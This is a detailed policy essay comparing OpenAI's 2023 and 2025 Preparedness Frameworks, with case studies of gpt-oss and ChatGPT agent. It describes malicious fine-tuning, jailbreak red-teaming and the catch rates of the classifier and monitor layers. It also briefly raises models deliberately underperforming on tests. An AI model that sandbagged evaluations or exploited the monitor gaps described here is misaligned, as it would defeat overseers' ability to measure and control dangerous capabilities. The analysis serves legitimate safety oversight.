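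OpenAI had a reason to rethink the compute trigger. It explains that advances in reasoning (training models to work through a problem at length before they answer) can unlock new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it releases better models more often. A rule tied to computing power would miss some of these improvements. That is a reason to add a better trigger, but the 2023 duty already covered any non-trivial change, not just increases in compute, and reasoning models would presumably have counted as a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI dropped the whole schedule, which loosened its duty to test during training. This isn't in the change log, which Mowshowitz had warned his readers not to rely on because it was incomplete.

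Neither framework sets a minimum length for testing. Four days before the 2025 framework appeared, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that automation had let the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The day after the new framework came out, Adler's *Clear-Eyed AI* proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models, so that a careful company wouldn't fall behind a hasty one. The cuts that the Financial Times described happened under the 2023 framework, whose promise of frequent testing did not prevent them.

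### Which models need a test

The 2023 framework did not list the models it covered. The 2025 framework gives four examples and a general rule, which covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks of that threshold. SAG decides unclear cases. The examples are easier than the rule to compare with the 2023 framework.

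| Case | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| A new frontier model for public release | Test | Test |
| The same model halfway through training | Test | Test only if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
| An agent that only OpenAI's staff use | Test the model inside it; no rule for the agent | Test if it substantially extends the capability frontier |
| An existing model, when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it or releases its weights | No specific rule | Test if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
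| An incremental update, or a small model distilled from a larger one | Test after any non-trivial change in capability | Test if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly |

The rows on agents and changed conditions describe new requirements. An agent is a model with tools and software that let it act over many steps, so it may be able to do things the model can't do alone. In 2023 OpenAI defined deployment as release "for external impact", which excluded agents used only by the company's own staff. The 2025 framework includes "significant agents deployed only internally". It also requires OpenAI to look again at an old model when its conditions of use change, for example when customers become able to retrain it.

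The change in the last row loosens the requirements. According to a footnote, if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model it has already found to be below High, the result "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Distilling a model means training a smaller one to imitate it, and quantizing a model means storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. "Safety measures" might mean only safeguards, but the footnote is in the section on which models to test, so the phrase most naturally includes tests.

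The exemption is sensible for most of these models, because a compressed copy of a harmless model is usually harmless too. However, OpenAI must test a distilled model if it turns out to be unexpectedly capable, and a company usually discovers unexpected capability by testing. OpenAI would notice a general jump in ability from its ordinary product performance tests, but it could more easily miss a jump in one narrow skill that those tests don't measure, such as planning virology experiments.

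The clause about existing Safeguards Reports has a similar effect higher up the scale. Once OpenAI has safeguards for High capability in biology, it can arguably apply them, without new capability tests, to a new model that might also be High but has no plausible chance of reaching Critical. This is a cautious approach to protection, but it could leave OpenAI knowing less about how far its models exceed the High threshold.

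OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as the new framework but published no safety report with it, saying that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and others had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of recent, powerful models. When CyberScoop asked about the policy for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to the "plausible chance" rule and to a 2023 commitment to prioritise tests "only on generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That second standard is much narrower than the framework's. If OpenAI took it literally, the best model it had ever made could go untested because a rival's was better.

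Meanwhile, researchers at SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, built a financial-adviser chatbot with 11 security rules and put it through more than 1,000 simulated cases. The chatbot was three times as likely to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse when it ran on GPT-4.1 as when it ran on the older GPT-4o. These were ordinary failures, such as leaking data, and they don't suggest that GPT-4.1 was anywhere near a High threshold, so OpenAI may well have applied its framework correctly. But a model can matter a great deal to the public without being a frontier model. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, said that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o and that many businesses would switch to it.

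### How hard OpenAI must push the model

A model can do poorly on a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the ability, because it refused to answer, or because the testers didn't know how to get its best performance. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability elicitation.

In 2023, OpenAI's standard for elicitation was the "worst known case". The company would test ordinary models with carefully tailored prompts, as well as "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. For biology, that meant training the model further to be good at making biological weapons. Readers at the time took this as a firm duty. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the procedure as fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, then testing the fine-tuned model with and without its safeguards.

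Under the 2025 framework, tests are meant to measure the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract from the version OpenAI plans to release. OpenAI will test with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software around a model that supplies tools and lets it work in steps) and a variant of the model that almost never refuses. It tailors these methods to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". If customers can only send the model requests, the framework doesn't call for fine-tuning except where OpenAI needs it to remove refusals.

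Removing a model's refusals reveals abilities it already has, while training it for a dangerous task can add new ones. On a hypothetical set of biology tasks, a score of 50% would indicate High capability. The model that OpenAI plans to sell scores 10%, mostly because it declines to answer. A variant that never refuses scores 40%, which reflects the model's existing ability. Training that variant on laboratory protocols raises its score to 55%. The model would then count as High under the 2023 standard, but not under the 2025 standard if OpenAI keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model.

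The argument for the newer standard is that nobody outside OpenAI can get the model that scores 55%. A terrorist with a subscription can use a model that scores 40% at most, and judging every model by the most dangerous version that could be built from it might restrict many harmless products. Mowshowitz liked the intention to match tests to expected conditions. He pointed out that OpenAI can then clear a model only on stated assumptions, such as that customers can't fine-tune it and that scaffolds are no better than today's, and has to test again when an assumption fails. The 2025 framework partly provides for retesting with its rule on changed deployment conditions.

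The assumption that worries me least on paper and most in practice is that OpenAI will keep the weights.

Someone who stole a model's weights could fine-tune the model as much as they liked, and theft isn't a kind of access that OpenAI expects to grant. In 2023 the worst-case score determined how tightly OpenAI had to guard a model, which made sense because a thief could produce that worst case. Under the 2025 framework, one High rating triggers both the safeguards against misuse and the stricter security. If OpenAI tests only for what a paying customer could do, it could rate a model below High, and guard it accordingly, even though a thief could raise its capabilities to High. OpenAI could avoid this by including thieves in its threat model, but the framework doesn't require that.

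The 2025 framework loosens the testing duty on fine-tuning but tightens it on settings, scaffolds and uncertainty. OpenAI now treats any single round of elicitation in a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and it promises to take that uncertainty into account. The framework also names scaffolds, which the 2023 version mentioned only in some of its threshold definitions and example tests.

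OpenAI also changed who or what does the testing. The example tests in the 2023 scorecard involved many people. In one, biologists with doctorates would write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others using GPT as well. In another, security professionals would look for bugs with and without the model's help. These tests were only illustrations, so OpenAI had not committed to running them.

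The 2025 framework makes only automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", compulsory. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical. Studies with human experts, laboratory trials and outside assessments are "deep dives", which OpenAI carries out if SAG wants more evidence. If a model stays under the indicative thresholds, SAG may conclude that it isn't High and ask for no further tests. A model that exceeds them isn't automatically classed as High, because the decision also depends on "holistic judgment".

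Setting the scores beforehand is good practice because it makes an awkward result harder to explain away. Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI can't avoid automated tests at this scale, but thought it very unwise to rely on them alone for a model near the borderline, especially if the model might be underperforming on purpose. He also regretted that OpenAI hadn't described the tests themselves, and referred readers instead to the system card for o3, the safety report published with the model. It was the first system card that OpenAI issued under the 2025 framework.

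### Steven Adler's objection

Before OpenAI withdrew the old commitment, Adler argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate the dangers of their models if they never test versions specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing new biological weapons. Only OpenAI had promised to test such versions. Adler called this commitment "truly laudable", but he couldn't tell from the published reports whether the company was keeping it.

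OpenAI had claimed to do at least part of this testing when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. It reported running automated and human evaluations throughout training, on versions with and without safeguards, using "custom fine-tuning and prompts". That phrase could describe the task-specific training that Adler wanted, or something much lighter, such as training the model not to refuse.

A reader of Adler's post objected that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds for it. The reply was that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Another commenter recalled saying in 2022, when his team was helping to start this kind of testing, that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. His colleagues assured him that it eventually would.

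After OpenAI published the 2025 framework, Adler's complaint shifted from the testing to how the company had handled the change. He accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and he thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he wrote on X, as CyberScoop reported, "I'd like OpenAI to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment".

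He is right about the log. Its sixth item begins "Provide more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and describes testing a version that approximates "the high end of expected elicitation". A reader without the 2023 text would not learn from this that OpenAI had once promised to train models for specific kinds of misuse and had now made that depend on access. The spokesperson's answers to CyberScoop about GPT-4.1 explain which releases OpenAI thinks are worth testing but don't address the dropped promise.

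### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI did this kind of fine-tuning for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 with weights that anyone can download. The 2025 framework names such fine-tuning only for releases of this kind. Outsiders can retrain the models however they like, and OpenAI can't take them back, so the expected access includes everything an attacker with enough skill and computing power might try.

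Before the release, OpenAI's researchers acted as adversaries and further trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, a method OpenAI called malicious fine-tuning. They tested whether this could bring the model to High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity under certain threat models. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below High and released it.

METR reviewed the method within a scope it described as "intentionally narrow". According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned better elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations within those limits, and they went to OpenAI's researchers and to SAG.

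The study is evidence that the 2025 standard can be as demanding as the old one, at least for an open-weight model in two categories. The experiments left out the third Tracked Category, AI self-improvement. That omission is fairly easy to defend, because OpenAI defines the High threshold there by how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, and an outsider's fine-tuning doesn't change that. The 14-day limit is more of a concern because it would tend to rule out slow work such as laboratory trials with human volunteers, which might have been the most informative check on the biology result. METR's involvement therefore supports the study's method more than its conclusion.

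### The test that OpenAI dropped

Under the 2023 framework, release depended on a model's post-mitigation score, which came from re-running the capability tests on the safeguarded model. In the ninth item of the 2025 change log, OpenAI calls this a "flawed approach" and replaces it with an assessment of each safeguard, but doesn't explain the flaw there.

One of the example entries from 2023 describes a model that can buy extra server space when it has enough help from other software, "but post-mitigations it fails". Suppose the safeguard is training that makes the model decline such purchases. When the testers run the evaluation again, the model declines and its score falls to zero. But the model still has the ability, and anyone who finds a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets round the refusals) can use it. The zero score therefore shows very little about how the model would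 respond to a determined attacker.

OpenAI had seen part of this problem, since it also promised to look for the "worst known case" in the safeguarded model. But the score then depends on how hard the testers try. With little effort they get a reassuring score of zero, while with enough they may get past the model's refusals and again measure its ability without safeguards.

The re-test also doesn't measure safeguards outside the model. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that it might lower a model's risk by releasing it only to trusted users. This reduces the danger but leaves the model unchanged, so its score on the capability test stays the same. The same is true of monitoring and banning accounts. In the first item of the change log, OpenAI writes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". Under the 2025 framework, the company has to set a separate measure of success for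 each safeguard.

Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the 2025 text was clearer about how evaluations and safeguards fit together, which is true of this provision. But the old re-test had some advantages that the new approach lacks. It took little work and would have immediately caught a safeguarded model that still answered dangerous questions. It also used the same four-level scale as the original test, so readers could see a model go from high to medium and ask why. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Capabilities Report as the old scorecard renamed, but the report covers only one of the scorecard's two columns. Separate measurements of each safeguard have replaced the other column, with no common scale or fixed rule for combining them.

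## What must be in place before a High-capability model is released?

OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. The 2023 framework required those safeguards to bring the model's risk score down to a fixed ceiling, whereas the 2025 framework requires them to satisfy the SAG and OpenAI Leadership that the remaining risk is small enough. The change gave OpenAI more discretion but also required it to prove more about each safeguard.

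### The 2023 ceiling

OpenAI's 2023 rule allowed it to deploy a model only if the post-mitigation score was Medium or lower. A forecast that the model would reach High was enough to stop deployment until safeguards were in place.

OpenAI had defined medium risk for each category, so readers could look up how much danger it would accept. In biology, a released model was allowed to help experts make a known weapon, but not to give meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

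OpenAI did not prescribe how to reduce a model's risk to medium. Its examples included training the model to refuse requests, removing material from the training data and alerting distribution partners. In a note under the rule, OpenAI added that "restricting deployment to trusted parties" could be an effective mitigation.

In one place, OpenAI wrote only that it was "aiming to keep" post-mitigation risk at medium or below. But it stated the limit firmly in both the introduction and the governance section, and treated it as the rule. In February 2025, two months before replacing the limit, OpenAI (2025) still described it as current policy in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

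The ceiling never had to stop the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models so far weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody outside the company has seen how strictly it would have applied the ceiling to a High model.

### The 2025 procedure

Under the 2025 framework, a model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys it. The company reaches that decision in six steps:

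1. OpenAI identifies the plausible ways in which severe harm could come about in this particular release. It considers malicious users separately from misaligned models.
2. For each of these paths to harm, it names safeguards that exist or that it needs to build.
3. For each safeguard, it chooses a way to measure how well the safeguard works and sets an "efficacy threshold", in effect a pass mark.
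4. It compiles the results in the Safeguards Report, with an assessment of the remaining risk and a note of any important limitations.
5. The SAG reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release.
6. OpenAI Leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

In an appendix, OpenAI describes three claims it could make about malicious users. Suppose a terrorist asks the model why a pathogen culture keeps dying. OpenAI could claim robustness, meaning that the model won't help even if the terrorist tries to trick it, and test this by measuring how much time and skill expert attackers need to get an answer. It could instead claim that usage monitoring would catch the terrorist before the help added up to serious harm, and test how often and how quickly its monitors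 detect such requests. Or it could claim trust-based access, meaning that the terrorist can't get an account with this ability, and check whether a banned customer can return under another name.

OpenAI needs to support only one claim for each path. It could therefore release a model that sometimes answers dangerous questions if it had good evidence that it would catch the people asking them. The examples aren't binding. OpenAI warns that they aren't a definitive checklist and that many of the techniques need further research.

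The protections also differ by category. OpenAI's table of thresholds lists safeguards against misuse for the public release of models rated High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, but only security controls for models rated High in self-improvement. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI would be content to sell anyone access to a model rated High in self-improvement, although he thought ordinary commercial caution would stop it. However, the general rule that High models need sufficient safeguards has no exception for self-improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the table. OpenAI calls the table's entries "guidelines", which suggests that the rule should prevail.

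None of the SAG's three listed options is a plain recommendation against release. Finding the safeguards insufficient has much the same effect, because the model can't be released until they meet the standard, but the SAG must then propose ways to proceed. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that pausing deployment or development would be a last resort and "potentially necessary". The 2025 framework omits that sentence.

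### Did OpenAI lift a ban on High-risk models?

The day after OpenAI published the 2025 framework, Goldman and Kahn reported that the company would now consider releasing models it judged to be "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. They added that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", so a reader would naturally conclude that the company had lifted a ban.

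Each half of the comparison is roughly accurate, but they describe different things. The old "medium" was a score for the model with its safeguards on, while the new "high" is a rating of what the model can do without them. The rules are much closer when the comparison starts from the same model each time:

| Model without safeguards | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| High, and the safeguards fall short | No release | No release |
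| High, and the safeguards are good enough | Release, if the score with safeguards is medium or lower | Release, if the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |

The 2023 document closed with an example of the kind of release that OpenAI had supposedly banned. In the scenario, a model scores high for persuasion risk, safeguards reduce the risk to medium, later tests and an outside audit confirm the reduction, and OpenAI approves the model for deployment. The model's risk is still high without the safeguards.

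When the first framework came out, Axios explained that OpenAI would score models before and after adding safeguards, then reported that only models with "a score of 'medium' or below" could be deployed. The second statement omitted that the limit applied to the score after safeguards, so anyone who remembered only that statement would understandably have read it as a ban on releasing High-capability models.

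Mowshowitz called the 2025 version both a "rather large retreat on the commitments" and "not a functional change". He reasoned that both versions deal with High risk by adding safeguards until OpenAI considers the risk gone. The 2023 text didn't say how, so he and others could hope that OpenAI would eventually see that ordinary safeguards weren't enough and that it had to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself. The 2025 text ended that hope because it set out OpenAI's plan, which was to rely on ordinary safeguards.

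He doubts that they can do it. He thinks filters, monitoring and identity checks make misuse harder, but nobody knows how to make them robust, and they mostly buy time. He is most sceptical about models well above the High threshold, where a single failure gives an attacker more. The objection also applies to the 2023 framework if it is read as allowing OpenAI to reach a medium risk score by the same means.

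### What the ceiling's removal changed

Under the 2023 rule, a critic who thought OpenAI had released a dangerous model could point to the definition of medium. If the model still gave useful help to a biology student with its safeguards in place, it was High and should not have been released. Under the 2025 rule, the critic can only dispute what "sufficiently" means.

The old score also depended on judgement. OpenAI never filled in the placeholder percentages, so someone still had to decide when help became "meaningfully improved", but they had a written description to compare the model with.

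The two frameworks could lead to different decisions about the same jailbreak. Suppose testers find one that gets past a High model's refusals once in fifty attempts, and OpenAI can't fix it before launch. On a strict reading of the 2023 framework, the model still helps a novice, so its score stays high and OpenAI can't release it to the public. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG could approve the release on the grounds that fifty attempts would set off the monitors, OpenAI would ban the account within a day, and making a weapon takes months.

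The newer result may well be better, because it accounts for more of the obstacles an attacker faces. It also gives a company under commercial pressure more arguments for going ahead with a release. Mowshowitz made this point about pressure when he wrote that OpenAI "is not tying its hands".

OpenAI must now gather more evidence. It must list the paths to harm, set a pass mark for each safeguard and write down the weaknesses in its own case, none of which the 2023 re-test required. The release standard is therefore labelled "vaguer" and the evidence requirement "tightened". In the change log, OpenAI covers the new evidence requirements well, in the items on safeguard guidelines, the two reports and the testing of safeguards. It also mentions that it dropped the low and medium levels, but not that medium had been the limit for release.

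### The first case: ChatGPT agent

OpenAI first had to use the new rule in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) described it as the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. It was the first release in which OpenAI's case for safety depended on safeguards instead of what the model couldn't do.

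According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The results of its capability tests were mixed. With its refusals removed, the agent did better than earlier models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but it scored below the median of 42% for scientists with doctorates. It did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 model. Seven outside experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but they also found errors that could set a fairly experienced person back by months.

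OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that several small improvements could together cross the threshold, even if each looked minor. It therefore treated the product as High. This lets the company add protection without first proving the danger, but readers don't learn whether OpenAI thinks the threshold has been crossed. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High in biology and chemistry.

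#### The safeguards

OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to map how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. They concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. They also identified the steps where failure would badly slow the attacker and AI help would matter most.

The resulting threat model has two paths to harm. In the first, a novice makes and uses a known biological agent, which is the case the 2025 framework uses to define High. In the second, an expert does the same or modifies the agent. By including experts, OpenAI went further in 2025 than the text of either framework required. The 2023 framework rated help for experts with known threats as only medium, so a released model could have offered it.

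OpenAI then built several layers of protection. It trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on research that could serve either medicine or an attack. A separate, fast classifier checks all traffic for biology, and a slower reasoning model examines whatever the classifier flags and can block an answer. Staff and automated systems look for suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can ban and, in extreme cases, report to the police. A bounty programme pays selected researchers to find jailbreaks after launch. In line with the trust-based claim, OpenAI was also preparing a less restricted version for vetted customers that would still block help with weapons.

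The card is a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report, and it includes these test results:

| What OpenAI or its partners tested | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to hard prompts from specialists with relevant doctorates | 87.9% safe, against 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini |
| The model's own answers to adversarial prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe, against 90.5% for o4-mini |
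| The classifier that looks for biology | Found 96.0% of biological content |
| The reasoning monitor, on difficult cases | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; about a third of what it flagged was harmless |
| Attacks by 16 specialists on the product before launch | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
| Attacks by the UK AI Security Institute over four rounds | Seven universal jailbreaks, each of which worked across many requests |
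| 40 hours of attacks by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation | Three partial vulnerabilities |

OpenAI patched the seven jailbreaks. It also resolved the 16 submissions before launch, either by changing the product or by deciding on review that its policy allowed the content. The British institute had seen the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't see, and it began testing on an earlier version of the safeguards. OpenAI planned to send it the updated system for further testing.

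The card doesn't give a single figure for how much gets through all the layers, but a rough estimate is possible. Out of 1,000 hard prompts, the model itself would answer about 121 unsafely. If the classifier sends 96% of those answers to the monitor, and the monitor catches 83.8% of what it receives, the monitor would stop about 97 and the other 24 would reach the user. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful because one jailbreak might fool both the model and the monitor. The tests also used different sets of prompts, and because these were chosen to be difficult, the rate in ordinary use would be far lower. A single unsafe answer wouldn't give someone a weapon. The estimate mainly shows why OpenAI's case depends on catching people who keep asking.

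#### The novice study and its limits

OpenAI also tested the safeguarded product on people. A contractor recruited participants with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes about making abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They had search engines and other ordinary resources for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. Average scores on abrin were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax they were 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect on people's ability to answer.

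That conclusion fits the numbers, but the researchers designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest one. The time limit is a more serious weakness. OpenAI's threat model describes weeks or months of persistent questions, while these participants had an hour per quiz after at least a day of practice. OpenAI cites the study as its reason for thinking that users couldn't piece together dangerous knowledge gradually over many sessions, but an hour-long quiz can't show much about that.

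Comparing novices who have the safeguarded product with novices who don't is close to the old post-mitigation test, which OpenAI had called flawed three months earlier. OpenAI was right to bring the method back as one piece of evidence among several, because it measures what a user can get out of the whole product.

#### How well the case met the rule

The published summary covers paths to harm, safeguards, test results and remaining risks, which is most of what the 2025 framework asks for, but it omits some of the pass marks. OpenAI states that it set the classifier to find at least 95% of biological content, and it fixed in advance the size of effect that the novice study would look for. It doesn't publish the internal thresholds that 16 submissions exceeded, or a minimum score for the model's training or for the reasoning monitor. An outsider can see that the monitor caught 83.8% of the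 difficult cases but can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch if the monitor had caught only 75%.

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after release. It judged this risk to be sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks are hard to find, users who look for dangerous material may lose their accounts, and it expected to discover and fix public jailbreaks quickly. These arguments are reasonable, but the last one doesn't apply to a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret.

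*Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praised the precautionary rating, the detailed system card and the outside testing as practices other developers could copy, but left open whether the framework succeeds in preventing misuse.

OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. In August 2026, for example, it treated updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and used the safeguards it had already described for GPT-5.6. Reusing safeguards saves effort and lets the company improve one set over time, but a weakness in them would affect every model that relies on them.

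### When a rival releases a dangerous model

These requirements assume that OpenAI's safeguards reduce the world's total risk. Section 4.3 of the 2025 framework, the marginal risk clause, covers a case in which they might not. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, people who want to do harm can use that system instead, and OpenAI's safeguards achieve less.

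OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

- It assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

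Weaker safeguards do little harm only if the attackers who would use OpenAI's model would otherwise have used a rival's, so the argument for the clause depends on this. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 1% yearly chance of a major attack, and OpenAI's model would add 0.01 percentage points with strong safeguards or 0.05 with weaker ones. If the risks simply add up, the total is 1.01% with strong safeguards and 1.05% with weaker ones. That 0.04-point increase is small beside the rival's 1%, but it would be the same size without the rival's model. The first condition could refer to the added risk as a share of the total or to its absolute size, and OpenAI hasn't said which.

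The third condition is also hard to apply because companies can protect their models in different ways. One company might refuse a larger share of dangerous questions but sell to anybody, while another refuses a smaller share but checks every customer's identity. Each could sincerely claim to be more protective and loosen its safeguards on that basis. Mowshowitz noticed this problem and suggested that OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's and that its protections should include all of the rival's and more, as judged by a trusted third party. He also wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain what it had done wrong.

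He otherwise had some sympathy for the clause. He thought publicly calling out a reckless rival could create good incentives, and that it was reasonable to respond when the situation had really changed. But he worried that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse, especially if the rival was well behind. The clause also lacks a promise to restore OpenAI's safeguards if the rival later adds its own or withdraws its model.

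Other critics were harsher. Goldman and Kahn quoted OpenAI as saying it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told them that OpenAI was signalling that none of its safety statements was "carved in stone", and he foresaw a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race was already "speeding up". The sentence they were reacting to isn't in the framework, whose version of the clause includes the conditions. OpenAI added the third condition expressly to avoid a race to the bottom. The conditions address part of the criticism, since OpenAI can't quietly match a reckless rival. But OpenAI checks its own compliance with them, and Marcus is right that a competitor's conduct can now change what the company requires of itself.

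Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This overstates the clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards for Critical systems but doesn't permit it to release a Critical model without adequate protection. OpenAI can also release a Critical model before any rival does if its safeguards are sufficient, as it decided they were for Astra in 2026.

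The 2023 release rule didn't refer to other companies' models, so the clause loosens the duty. The change log lists it in the eleventh item, which opens "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", as though the 2023 framework already had that focus.

OpenAI must publicly announce any use of the clause. The system card for ChatGPT agent contains no such announcement, and OpenAI wrote that it had put its High safeguards in place for the later gpt-5-thinking and GPT-5.6 releases. None of these releases is known to have relied on the clause.

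### Rivals in the ordinary review

Other companies' models can also affect the decision under section 4.2, without any of these conditions. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI bases this on a review of other developers' models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds and on public evidence about their safeguards.

If a rival had already released a model with High biological capability and no safeguards, OpenAI might prepare to launch its own High model with a weak identity check. The SAG could decide that the check would be inadequate if the rival's model weren't available, but that the launch adds little risk because it is. It could then find that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk "associated with the proposed deployment". OpenAI wouldn't have lowered any formal requirement, so it arguably wouldn't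 have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, announce anything or stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI may have meant the baseline only as background, since section 4.3 would be nearly pointless if the SAG could quietly do the same thing under section 4.2. A rival's unprotected model might even be a reason for more caution, for example if an attacker could use the two models together. OpenAI could settle the question by stating that the SAG may accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release only if the three conditions in section 4.3 are met. As written, the provision makes the release standard even vaguer and lets OpenAI loosen it in ways that outsiders would struggle to detect.

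In the public system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI justifies the launch by pointing to its own safeguards and doesn't argue that rivals had already raised the risk. It comes closest when it cites FAR.AI's finding that the product seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models FAR.AI had tested. But the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) worked from a longer internal report, and the card doesn't record how much weight, if any, the SAG gave to the risk rivals' models already posed.

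## What must happen while a Critical model is still being developed?

OpenAI's duties for a High model mostly begin at release. A Critical model could do severe harm before then, because someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could carry out an attack on its own during a test. Both frameworks therefore restrict how OpenAI develops such a model. The 2025 rule, which uses the word "halt", is stricter in some respects, but it lets OpenAI set the condition for ending a halt.

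### The 2023 rule

OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its post-mitigation score was High or lower. If it forecast that a model would reach Critical without safeguards, it had to have safeguards ready to bring the score back to High "by the time we reach that risk level".

OpenAI illustrated this with a hypothetical scenario. The Preparedness team discovers a better way to prompt its models, and its revised estimates suggest that a model in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for an urgent review. SAG and the CEO accept the forecast, and OpenAI stops training the model although it isn't dangerous yet. Training resumes once safeguards are in place to keep the score at High. An outside auditor confirms that the safeguards do this before the model crosses into Critical, if OpenAI can find a qualified one.

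The rule exempted "safety-enhancing development", so researchers could keep working to make a model safer. They could keep making it more capable only if OpenAI could reasonably assure itself that this was safe.

OpenAI also wrote that it needed "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so". For a cyber model, that would mean evidence that it wouldn't attack a well-protected target on its own initiative. The condition didn't cover misuse, because a model that attacked whenever a criminal told it to would still meet it.

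The ceiling was awkward to apply during training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in the process, so for much of its development there may be no safeguarded version to score. Disconnecting the computers from the internet makes a model in training safer, and OpenAI counted containment as a mitigation. But rerunning the capability tests wouldn't have measured its effect, or that of other safeguards outside the model.

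### The 2025 rule

For each Critical capability, the table of thresholds in the 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". A Critical model must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm during development. Section 4.4 requires safeguards even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, whether or not it plans to release them.

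| Provision | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| When development must stop | When OpenAI reaches or forecasts Critical and the safeguards aren't ready | When a model reaches Critical and OpenAI hasn't specified a Critical standard | Loosened |
| Risk that may remain during development | Up to the level of High | Whatever remains once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it | Tightened, vaguer |
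| Safety work during a halt | Exempt | No exemption | Tightened |
| Evidence that the model is aligned | Required | One of several acceptable arguments | Loosened |
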